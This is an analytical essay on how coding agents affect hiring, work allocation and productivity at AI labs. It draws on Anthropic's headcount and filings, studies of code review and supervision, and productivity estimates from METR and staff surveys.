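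The argument is convincing for much engineering work, but routine progress still involves judgement. Someone has to decide which failures are worth fixing and whether a gain on a small model will carry over to a large one. The gain in the weak-to-strong study, for example, didn't carry over cleanly.

The evidence better supports the view that models are learning to choose experiments. People had a clear advantage in choosing problems in late 2026, and it is unclear how long that will last. Much depends on whether labs can build a reliable automatic judge of research. Kirgis and colleagues note that such a judge could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning, because it would give models the fast feedback that research normally lacks. Labs don't yet seem to have one, since models still score close to chance on *TASTE*, so for now the feedback has to come from experienced researchers.

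## Whom are the labs hiring?

Anthropic's recruitment sped up as the share of AI-written code rose, whereas it should have slowed if agents were replacing engineers at the labs. *What Anthropic's IPO prospectus reveals* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company had 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026. That is more than five times as many as in November 2024, three months before Claude Code appeared.

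### Headcount since 2023

The figure of 5,300 comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. It is the most reliable figure because investors can sue over errors in such a filing. The earlier figures are rougher. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* covers 2023, Contrary Research covers 2024 and 2025, and an anonymous *Private Company Research Note* gives the two figures for early 2026.

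| Date | Employees at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Later in 2023 | 300 |
| November 2024 | About 950 |
| During 2025 | 1,097 |
| Start of 2026 | 2,300 |
| End of March 2026 | About 3,000 |
| End of September 2026 | 5,300 |

If the anonymous note is about right, Anthropic's headcount grew by 700 in the first quarter of 2026 and by 2,300 in the next six months, as many people as it had employed at the start of the year. During those six months, Claude's share of merged code passed 80%.

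Anthropic did slow its hiring once. In November 2024, Amodei said the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 and was deliberately recruiting more slowly, with a preference for senior staff. Coding agents can't have been the cause, because Claude Code had not yet come out. The slowdown seems to have been real, since the headcount was only 1,097 at some point in 2025. By the start of 2026, it had more than doubled.

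There is less evidence about hiring at the other labs. Pasricha reports that OpenAI grew from 375 people in February 2023 to 770 later that year. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus like Anthropic's, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, expects OpenAI to go public in 2027. Google DeepMind's hiring is hard to separate from that of its much larger parent company. The best evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which was growing exceptionally fast.

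The total also doesn't show what jobs the new people do. The 5,300 includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and a company can double in size without adding engineers. Job postings give a rough idea of the mix of roles.

### Sales jobs and engineering jobs

Epoch AI found that over about a year, "go-to-market" roles, meaning sales and related work, went from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. These roles became the largest category at both companies.

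This shift does not necessarily mean the labs are seeking fewer engineers, because a share can fall while the number rises. All other roles together fell from 83% to 69% of Anthropic's openings. With 200 openings in both years, that would be a drop from 166 jobs to 138, but if total openings doubled to 400, it would be a rise to 276. The number of other jobs rises if total openings grow by more than about 20% at Anthropic, or about 14% at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, so its openings probably grew by well over 20%.

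Labs are hiring more sales staff to serve large customers. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and 250 of them pay at least $10 million. Customers of that size usually expect someone to negotiate the contract, answer their security department's questions and help connect the product to their own systems. Some of this work is technical, even when a company classifies it as sales.

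Job postings are a poor guide to the size of a team. Epoch AI points out that they describe the jobs a company wants to fill, and that a single "Research Engineer" listing might lead to ten hires, one or none. Even the number of listings is uncertain. Rocketlist's *The AI Hiring Index* counted 952 open roles at OpenAI in July 2026, while FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* counted 749 on August 21. The two trackers may use different methods to count a job advertised in several cities, or OpenAI may have closed many listings between the two counts.

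By both counts, OpenAI had hundreds of vacancies, many of them for engineers, at a time when nearly all of its staff used Codex. Of the ten listings that FirstIn found had been open longest, eight were for engineers, and five had "Software Engineer" in the title. Most had been open for more than two years. FirstIn suggests that such jobs have demanding requirements or poor pay, or that candidates keep turning them down. It seems more likely that a fast-growing company keeps a general listing up permanently and hires many people through it.

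Research hiring is even harder to track. The undated *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found only seven research postings at OpenAI, compared with 31 for product engineering, although the company had ten named research teams. It offers three possible reasons: the research teams were full, they recruited privately, or OpenAI had shifted from research to selling products.

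Private recruitment probably explains a good part of it. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a prominent researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs and the creator of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. People like that rarely apply through a careers page. It also lists ServiceNow's head of marketing and the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes, so OpenAI was competing for senior commercial staff too. Labs may also hire a well-known researcher partly to keep that person away from a rival, and such a hire is weak evidence of how much work there is to do.

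### Spending on people and on chips

According to a chart by R&D World, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than the research budgets of drug companies such as Merck and Eli Lilly. That is about $1.8 million for each of its 5,300 employees, many of whom do no research. Some of the spending may be pay in shares, but most of it probably went on computing.

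Anthropic's spending on computing has grown much faster than its staff. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Annualized, that is about a ninetyfold increase, while headcount rose about eighteenfold. Annual spending per employee rose from roughly $1.4 million to $7.5 million.

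Much of the company's computing is used to answer customers' requests. A model that serves ten times as many customers needs far more chips but not ten times as many engineers, so computing can grow faster than staff without the company replacing people with machines.

Revenue per employee has the same problem. Fried puts Anthropic's at $6.6 million, just below the $7.2 million at the chip company Nvidia. In 2024 Anthropic's revenue was $386 million, by Parekh's account of the filing, or about $0.4 million for each of the 950 people it had that November. Agents may have contributed to this sixteenfold rise, but most of it came from demand for the product.

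### Generalists and specialists

Nolan reports that Boris Cherny's team at Anthropic hires mostly generalists, because many traditional programming skills matter less when AI handles the implementation. Cherny wrote that "the model can fill in the details."

The reasoning fits the way Cherny's team works. If a product needed a web page, a database and a program that runs on the customer's laptop, a team might once have hired a specialist for each. If Claude can write adequate code for all three, one person who understands what the customer needs can build the whole product, without the delays of passing work between specialists. Cherny told Nolan that his team built Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, in about a week and a half, largely by using Claude Code.

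But Cherny's team makes an application, and models have learned from a great deal of similar public code. Several of OpenAI's long-standing vacancies are much more specialised. One is for a software engineer in "collective communication", the software that lets thousands of chips exchange their results during training, and another is for power management. A mistake in this work can hold up a whole cluster, and models have fewer public examples of it to learn from. OpenAI first posted both jobs before agents were writing much of its code, so they may reflect older needs, but it was still advertising them in August 2026.

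The two preferences may well coexist. A generalist with an agent can do routine work in many areas, but a team still needs someone who can tell when the agent's work in a difficult area is wrong.

### Why recruit engineers if agents write the code?

The number of engineers a lab needs is roughly the amount of work divided by how much each engineer produces. A lab with enough work for 100 engineers without AI would need 67 if agents made each one 1.5 times as productive. If the amount of work also tripled, the lab would need 200.

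Without agents, the lab would have needed 300 engineers. Someone outside it would see only that the engineering staff had doubled, and might conclude that agents had saved no labour. Anthropic's headcount therefore can't show whether it would have needed more engineers without agents. It does show that any such saving was smaller than the growth in work.

Anthropic's work grew. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It had new products to maintain, larger clusters to run and more customers to protect from outages and attacks.

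Agents also create some of the extra work by making more projects worth doing. If an internal tool would save a company $300,000 but take $400,000 of engineers' time, it isn't worth building. If agents make the engineers 1.5 times as productive, the cost falls to about $267,000 and the tool becomes worthwhile. Anthropic's engineers said in 2025 that about a quarter of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude.

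Companies have a further reason to hire, especially if they use agents heavily. If human attention limits what agents can produce, as Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic, hiring another engineer lets the company use more agents. Better agents then make each engineer more valuable, at least until the agents need so little supervision that one person can direct all the work the company wants done.

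The share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor guide to its staffing, as a comparison of Snap and Anthropic shows. Evan Spiegel, chief executive of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, said AI generated 65% of its new code, and in April 2026 the company laid off about 1,000 people. Anthropic had a higher share but was adding hundreds of people a month. Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and an activist investor was pressing it to cut costs.

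### Deciding, executing and delivering

The Snap case comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2026). *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* argues that more capable models won't lead to mass layoffs of engineers. It describes software development as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. Agents compress the middle layer, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the outer two resist automation for reasons that better models won't remove by themselves.

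Narayanan and Kapoor support this by examining layoffs that companies or journalists attributed to AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Intuit cut about 3,000 jobs in May, and its chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with it. They say they found a similar gap between the story and the facts in every case they examined.

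They also cite official records. In March 2025, New York State added a box about AI to the form that companies must file before a mass layoff. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in that time. Companies may prefer not to tick the box, so the true number could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to support claims of mass replacement.

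The survey Narayanan and Kapoor cite fits their argument less well than they acknowledge. In a poll of more than 1,000 executives, only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they were already using, while 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the second figure shows that executives believe misleading stories. They may be right, but the people who were cut still lost their jobs because of AI, or at least because of what their employers expected from it.

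The sandwich model, in which people do the start and end of a task and AI does the middle, describes the labs fairly well. Engineers there who no longer write code by hand spend much of their time on the start and end, and the new sales staff work almost entirely on delivery.

An obvious objection is that the sandwich describes the models of mid-2026 and will go out of date. Amodei roughly agrees. Nolan reports that in January 2026 Amodei predicted AI might handle most or all of software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. People at Google DeepMind were still involved in most code changes in September 2026, so that would have to change very quickly for the prediction to come true there.

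Amodei could still be right about the direction even if the change comes later than he predicted. Part of "deciding" is a skill, and models have been getting better at it. They already match experts at choosing experiments when the goal is fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case where the obstacle is other people. Even if an agent writes perfect code, a bank won't install the program until its own security staff approve it, and someone at the seller has to take responsibility if it fails.

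The labs' hiring can't settle the argument yet, because both sides would expect plenty of it in 2026. Labs need engineers if people will always have to decide and deliver, but a lab whose revenue is growing fourteenfold needs them now even if models will take over those jobs in a year or two. A lab that kept growing for several years after it stopped recruiting engineers would suggest that models had taken over the work, but no such lab exists so far.

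### Junior staff

Most of the effect also doesn't show up in layoffs, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out. A company that fires experienced people has to pay severance, damages morale and loses knowledge that its agents depend on. Leaving vacancies unfilled does the company less harm, but it hurts people trying to get their first job.

In the wider economy, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Nolan notes that openings for entry-level software engineers fell as AI wrote more code, but adds that other factors were depressing the market and that nobody has shown that AI caused the decline.

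Part of the explanation may be a change in the kind of work on offer. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* summarises a working paper by the economists Khosravi and Liu, who analysed 77.8 million job postings from 2021 to mid-2025. After ChatGPT appeared, the employers most exposed to AI shifted the mix of their postings from the roles that are easiest to automate towards those that need judgement and communication, though they didn't necessarily advertise fewer jobs overall. Beginners have traditionally done much of the routine work. But the data end only a few months after the first coding agents came out, so they mostly reflect the effects of chatbots.

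No comparable data exists for the labs. Anthropic's headcounts aren't broken down by age or experience, and a "Software Engineer" job can go to a recent graduate or to someone with twenty years of experience. Amodei's preference for senior people dates from 2024, before agents could have prompted it. Far more people also want to work at a lab than it can hire, so it might hire few beginners whatever its agents could do.

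Cherny's preference for generalists could help or hurt junior candidates. If much of what experienced programmers learned no longer applies, a graduate who has used agents throughout a degree is at less of a disadvantage. But the job now consists largely of judging code, which today's senior engineers learned to do by writing it. A lab that hires only people who already have that judgement depends on other employers to train them, and those employers have been advertising fewer entry-level jobs.

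## Which tasks take up the freed hours?

Nobody has measured what technical staff at the labs do with the time agents save them. In its 2025 study, Anthropic said it couldn't tell whether the time went into more engineering, other duties, prompting Claude and checking its output, or life outside work. In its questionnaire, Anthropic asked people who spent longer on a task to explain why, but didn't ask the others what they did with the time they saved.

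On balance, staff reported spending slightly less time on almost every kind of task on the form. If they were still working full weeks, the time they saved must have gone to something the form didn't list.

METR asked the 349 technical workers in its 2026 survey how they divided their working time between activities, but lacked the capacity to analyse the answers. It also recommended a similar survey inside the major AI companies. For now, the evidence comes from lab staff's own accounts, a few company records and studies of programmers outside the labs.

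### The review queue

The strongest evidence is for code review. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that human review had become a bottleneck as the company produced more code, and called this a sign of Amdahl's law.

Suppose a team's agents produce 20 changes a day. The engineer who reviews them can read 12 with care in an eight-hour day, at 40 minutes each, so the backlog grows by eight changes a day. After a five-day week it stands at 40, which is more than three days of work for the reviewer even if the agents stop. The team has four ways out:

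| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Review less carefully | Each change gets 24 minutes instead of 40, and more bugs get through |
| Bring in a second engineer | Review takes up two thirds of that person's day as well |
| Let an AI system clear eight changes | The other 12 still get 40 minutes each, but no person reads the eight |
| Have the agents produce less | The team merges 12 changes a day and gains nothing from the agents' extra speed |

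Only the second response uses up freed hours. If agents had saved the second engineer a full eight-hour day of typing, more than five of those hours would now go to reading what the agents wrote.

Before Anthropic automated its reviews, only 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Many of the others may not have needed any. But output per engineer had tripled in a year, and customers complained that overstretched developers were skimming pull requests.

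After review was automated, the share of code changes that received substantive comments rose to 54%. The increase came from AI reviewers, so it isn't evidence that people were reading more closely. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then the system checks their findings to remove false alarms and ranks the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs customers $15–25 on average, so reviewing all 20 changes in the example would cost $300–500 a day. The AI reviewers found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines.

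Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Some probably ignored a wrong finding without marking it, so the true error rate may be higher. The figure also leaves out bugs that the reviewers missed.

Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that having Claude automatically review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so adding the automated review would improve on human review alone, provided someone acted on the warnings. The result is much weaker support for replacing human reviewers, because it doesn't show how many bugs Claude would have missed that human reviewers caught.

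### Taking people out of review

In March 2026 Anthropic said that its AI reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests, because that was still a decision for people. By July this was no longer true for parts of Claude Code. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar said that a designated engineer still read every change to the most critical parts, but that Claude increasingly reviewed changes to the outer layers by itself.

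The team took more than six months to cut back human code review. At first people reviewed everything. The team then dropped human review for files where Claude seemed to be catching all the problems. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases so that later versions of the automated reviewer don't miss the same kind of bug. Engineers therefore use some of the time they once spent reviewing code to improve the automated reviewer.

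The volume of code helps explain the hurry. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that changes to Anthropic's main shared repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. If each person carefully reviewed 12 changes a day, covering September's volume would take 2,500 people, nearly half of the company's staff.

In Claude Code's own repository, an automated classifier decides whether a change needs approval from two people, one or none. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. The team also tracks incidents and reverted changes to check that people don't spend the time saved on review repairing damage.

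From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that quality held up. But the time people spend on repairs depends on the number of reverts, which may not have fallen. If a team goes from 100 merges with five reverts to 200 merges with six, the share falls by 40% but the number rises. A larger proportion of small, harmless changes would also lower the share without better review.

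Automated review can waste effort too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and an automated reviewer that focused mostly on code that predated the change. This mainly wastes computing, but someone has to notice it and adjust the system.

The remaining human review is often brief. According to a summary of an earlier talk by the technical publisher O'Reilly, Wu said that reviewers skim most pull requests for obvious problems and poor design, and assume that the code works. The author is responsible for the change from start to finish, including bugs that appear after release. Without that responsibility, Wu said, junior engineers would submit piles of pull requests and senior engineers would be "drowning in AI-generated stuff". This moves some of the checking from reviewers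 to authors, so a fall in official review time would overstate the hours saved.

Code review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code through the team, as Wang acknowledges. Wu said in the earlier talk that engineers still had to understand every line their agents wrote, partly so they could respond quickly to incidents. By October, according to InfoQ, the team was saying that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Both statements can be true if each engineer understands only their own changes, but understanding every line becomes harder as the number of changes grows.

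Programmers outside the labs also report that code review is a bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of them, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in review being named as the bottleneck. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) cites a Harvard study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms as better evidence that code is arriving faster than developers can read it.

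### Directing agents and repairing their work

People supervising an agent have to explain the task, watch for mistakes as it works and correct the result. The best evidence on how this affects their time comes from outside the labs.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first round had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, 95 of whom took part in both. Participants came from 28 countries, though 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand. In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant, and 2% said they spent more.

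Of the six tasks on the questionnaire, only code review took more time on average. The increase was tiny, with a score of 3.15 on a five-point scale where 3 meant no change. As in Anthropic's survey, the saved hours seem to have gone to something the questionnaire didn't list.

Vella and Blincoe suggest that at least some of the freed hours went to "supervisory engineering work", their term for directing an AI system, judging its output and correcting its mistakes. This is plausible, and many participants' written comments fit it. But Vella and Blincoe didn't measure supervision directly, and the time could also have gone to meetings or shorter working days. The study's second round took place two months after Claude Code's research preview, so the answers mostly describe chatbots and code completion. Agents need fewer instructions per line of code but produce far more code to supervise.

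Between February and May 2026, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents. The interviewees came from 12 organisations, mostly large technology companies, and 18 used agents in their own daily work. Sixteen said implementation had become faster, and none said it had slowed down.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish work that faster coding made more noticeable from work that agents created. Gathering requirements, coordinating with other teams and deploying software had always taken a long time, but people noticed this less when coding was slow too. "Writing code isn't the slow bit, it never was," one interviewee said. The new work is mainly reviewing agents' code and evaluating how agents behave. In a follow-up survey of 80 people who build such agents, at least 71% agreed with each change that Lyu and colleagues described. But because these people's product is also an agent,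 they would have to evaluate its behaviour even if they wrote all their code by hand. The interviews therefore probably overstate how much of this work comes from using agents.

In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They compared 404 engineers' use of coding agents with their commits (saved code changes) over five weeks in summer 2026. They also analysed an anonymous survey of 412 employees, in which technical staff reported that a coding agent had saved them a median of 10 hours in the past week. They weren't asked what they did with those hours.

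The survey asked respondents what had made them lose time. Of 67 usable answers, 49% described wrong or low-quality output, such as a fix that looked plausible but treated only the symptom. Another 21% mentioned prompting and steering the agent, and 18% mentioned checking its work. These percentages measure how common each complaint was, not how many hours each problem took.

Using AI tools also creates some work for colleagues. Of the 299 employees who answered a question about it, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely than others to have handled such material (73% against 50%). The reported saving of 10 hours doesn't account for this time, because each person was describing only their own tool.

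The labs have similar stories, such as the cleanup work at Anthropic and the OpenAI team's lost Fridays, but fewer numbers. Better models should reduce the repair needed for each change. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal by mid-2026.

If engineers merge eight times as much code with the same rate of bugs, they also merge eight times as many bugs. Agents can fix many of these, but a person still has to deal with the rest, so engineers may not spend less time on repairs.

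### Postponed work and extra experiments

Staff also use the freed hours for jobs they had put off. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

Four years is about 920 working days, or a little over one day per fix, which is believable for someone repairing unfamiliar code. But Anthropic gives the project as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it shouldn't be counted as four years saved. The project made the service more reliable, and the only freed hours it took up were those the engineer spent overseeing Claude, which Anthropic doesn't report.

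In a more ambitious example that Shihipar gave Willison, Anthropic rewrote Bun, the software that runs Claude Code, in a different programming language. Bun's creator had spent about a year writing the original by hand. Programmers have traditionally avoided rewriting large working programs from scratch because it takes a long time and tends to bring back old bugs. But Shihipar said such rewrites make sense if a program has good tests, because the old code serves as a detailed specification for the new version.

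Some small repairs no longer take up anyone's time. Wu once introduced a minor bug and later set out to fix it, but found that a colleague's Claude had already merged a fix. The colleague had scheduled that Claude to look for complaints left unanswered for 24 hours. By July, a version of Claude that works in the company's Slack channels was producing 65% of the product engineering pull requests for Wu's team. Staff could tell it to respond to every bug report without starting a new session each time.

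At JetBrains, 44 people described something they had done in the past month only because they had an agent. Of these, 36% described work in an unfamiliar language or area, 25% described tasks they would otherwise have postponed or passed on, and 23% described prototypes or experiments. One engineer mentioned a problem that would have taken weeks, "so we would never have picked it up".

About a quarter of Claude-assisted work at Anthropic in 2025 was new in this sense, including the interactive dashboards that staff mentioned. METR suspects that AI draws people towards tasks that have become quick but don't matter much, and uses a dashboard of this kind as an example. The 800 fixes, by contrast, solved a problem that clearly affected the service.

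The value of extra experiments is harder to judge, because most experiments fail even when they are worth running. One Anthropic employee said that Claude, with minimal help, produced results in a day or two that would have been mildly impressive from a junior colleague. A researcher can run several such projects at once, which takes a lot of computing but little human time. Someone still has to read the results, and this can take longer than setting up the experiment.

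The JetBrains data suggest that much agent use is exploratory. In 89% of their evaluations of coding agents, technical staff had used the agent for something other than writing code, most often data analysis (52%), brainstorming (49%) or research (44%). When asked what value the week's work had produced, 59% named experiments and learning that hadn't yet brought a tangible benefit.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Up to two fifths of the tokens had no relation to the number of commits that week. Some of these tokens went into useful analysis and some were wasted, but the usage records don't show which. The records also measure the agents' effort, so they don't show how the engineers spent the time they saved.

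### Choosing among ideas

More ideas seem worth trying when building them takes less work. Anthropic reports an "explosion" of new ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations among its staff, far more than the company can pursue.

Wu told Willison that the time between having an idea and building it had fallen from six to twelve months to perhaps a week. A team that can try an idea every week instead of every six months needs about fifty good ideas a year rather than two, and someone has to decide each time whether the result deserves more work. Wu said that delegating routine implementation had freed her team to think about what users needed, and she advised engineers to develop better business sense.

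Quickly built prototypes also give staff more to evaluate. When no engineer wants to build an idea, the product managers on Wu's team build a first version themselves to persuade one. The team releases features to Anthropic's employees first and ships only those that enough of them keep using. This replaces some argument with evidence, but employees spend time trying features that never ship. Willison observes that waiting for someone else's decision is a more noticeable delay when coding is quick.

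A team that chooses the wrong things to build can greatly increase its output with little extra benefit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a moderate increase in new apps across four major app marketplaces, but no increase in overall app use. New apps may take time to gain users, and lab research doesn't compete for attention the way apps do. But the finding supports Wu's view that knowing what to build has become more important. There is good evidence that lab staff spend time deciding what to build, but nobody has reported how many hours.

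### Evening work

Some people may not be freeing any hours. Wu said many people had told her that each night they plug in their laptop, open several Claude Code sessions, lock the screen and then direct the agents by phone from the couch.

This shows that agents make it easier to work in the evening and that some people do, but not how many of them work at Anthropic or whether they work less during the day. No lab seems to have published figures on whether agents changed its staff's working hours.

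The missing figures matter for any estimate of productivity. Someone who goes from 40 hours a week to 50 should produce up to 25% more without any improvement in output per hour. If that person also uses agents, it is easy to credit the agents with output that came from the extra hours.

### Which uses add output

| Use of time | Effect | Evidence from the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed work and extra experiments | Adds output, though its value varies widely | Good examples, but no figures for hours |
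| Choosing among ideas | Makes the output more valuable if people choose well | Accounts from Anthropic and its staff |
| Reviewing and testing agents' code | Keeps quality constant as the volume of code grows | The strongest, including company records |
| Directing agents and repairing their output | A cost created by the agents | Staff accounts, with better data from elsewhere |
| Evening work | Adds output by adding hours | One anecdote |

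Requirements, coordination and deployment count as uses of the freed hours that add output, because a project can't ship without them and they took time before agents existed. Review is harder to classify. Engineers reviewed each other's code before agents, too, and a careful reviewer sometimes improves a change, but most of the additional review exists only because agents write so much code.

Demirer and colleagues offer an explanation for why so much of the saved time goes back into human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, AI use per hour of human work rises by only about 2.5%. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich, in which people and agents do different parts of the same job. The estimate doesn't come from the labs, and it could change as agents learn to do more of the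 human parts. Anthropic's decision to let some changes merge without human approval is an early example of that shift.

Agents free less time for new work than they save on writing code, because engineers also have to supervise them. Suppose an engineer no longer spends 15 hours a week writing code, but spends six more hours reviewing agents' changes and three directing and correcting the agents. That leaves six hours for new work. If better automated review cut the six hours of reviewing to two, the engineer would have ten hours for new work, even if the agents wrote code no faster.

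## How much more does each person produce?

An engineer whose agents save 15 hours of coding a week but need nine hours of supervision can do 40 hours' worth of work in 34, an uplift of about 1.2x (40 ÷ 34). The published figures for lab staff are much higher. Merged code per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold since 2024, and the median respondent in a poll of its research staff claimed four times the output. In METR's controlled trials, the results for open-source developers ranged from a slowdown to a modest gain. These estimates cover different people and models, but they disagree mainly because they measure different things.

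### Eight times the code

The average amount of code merged per person at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. According to METR, it reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The average covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. Salespeople submitting occasional changes would have lowered it, so new contributors are unlikely to explain the rise.

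Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but doesn't say by how much. Thomas Kwa tried to work that out in METR's July analysis. The conclusions are his own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them.

Kwa treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version, a Cobb-Douglas function, uplift equals M^β, where M is the factor by which code increased and β is the share of working time spent coding before agents. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people suggested, and assumes that AI helps only with code. With M at 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

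The result depends heavily on β, which nobody measured at the labs. It also depends on how much longer AI-written code is than a person's code for the same task. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI added about 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the true factor could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise in code would be only about a 4.4-fold rise after adjusting for the extra length.

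| Share of time spent coding before agents | Uplift if useful code rose 8x | Uplift if useful code rose 4.4x |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 2.1x |
| 70% | 4.3x | 2.8x |

Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent rise. AI already wrote most of the company's code at the end of 2025, and newer models don't seem to write much wordier code, yet code per person more than tripled over the next six months.

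The formula assumes that extra code can replace some of a researcher's other work, but only up to a point. Changing that assumption has surprisingly little effect on the estimated uplift. If code were of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers would spend their freed time thinking, and agents would need to make coding about 23 times faster for code output to rise eightfold. Kwa gets an uplift of 2.75x in that case. If code could replace most other work, researchers would now code almost all day, and agents would need to make coding only about four times faster to get the same eightfold rise. The uplift is then 3.07x.

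Kwa also considers that AI may speed up unimportant code much more than important code, which seems likely. This lowers the estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5x.

All of these calculations assume that researchers write more code only when it helps their research. That is doubtful, because directing an agent can be fun and takes little effort. METR staff have used agents to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa accepts that such work could bring the true uplift below 2x but thinks it unlikely. The calculations also leave out AI's help with work other than coding, which lowers their estimates. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x.

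### Four times the output

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams. They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, adds that the answers varied widely and had a geometric mean of around 4x. (The geometric mean of 2x and 8x is 4x. It gives very large answers less influence than an ordinary average does.)

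Because respondents compared Mythos Preview with no AI, the 4x includes the gains they already had from earlier models. Anthropic had also surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model. Their estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x. The sample was very small, yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to judge whether the model could automate research.

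The two surveys had different respondents, 16 people in one and 130 in the other, so the twofold difference between their medians could easily have causes other than the change of models. If both medians were right, staff doubled their output by changing models. This is possible, since code per person also more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

The code figures don't fully support the 4x either. In the quarter when Anthropic ran the poll, each person produced 5.8 times as much code as before, which is an uplift of 2.4x by Kwa's formula. To get 4x, coding would need to have taken nearly 80% of researchers' time before agents, or AI would need to have made the non-coding half of their work almost three times as productive. Neither seems likely for people whose work includes choosing problems and judging results.

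Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The timing probably also inflated their estimates. Mythos Preview was new to the staff in March, and people trying a much better model tend to notice first the jobs it has made easy. They notice the jobs it didn't speed up only later, when those jobs hold up their work.

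In the first weeks of internal use, staff also credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, each was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it wouldn't have found contributions that staff had underrated.

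In METR's survey of technical workers, the reported gain from AI depended on whether the question was about speed (3x) or value (1.4x to 2x). The answers about value also depended on the wording. METR asked in one version how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and in another how many copies of the respondent, without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement.

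Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about its earlier findings on overconfidence, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to finish a long survey about AI.

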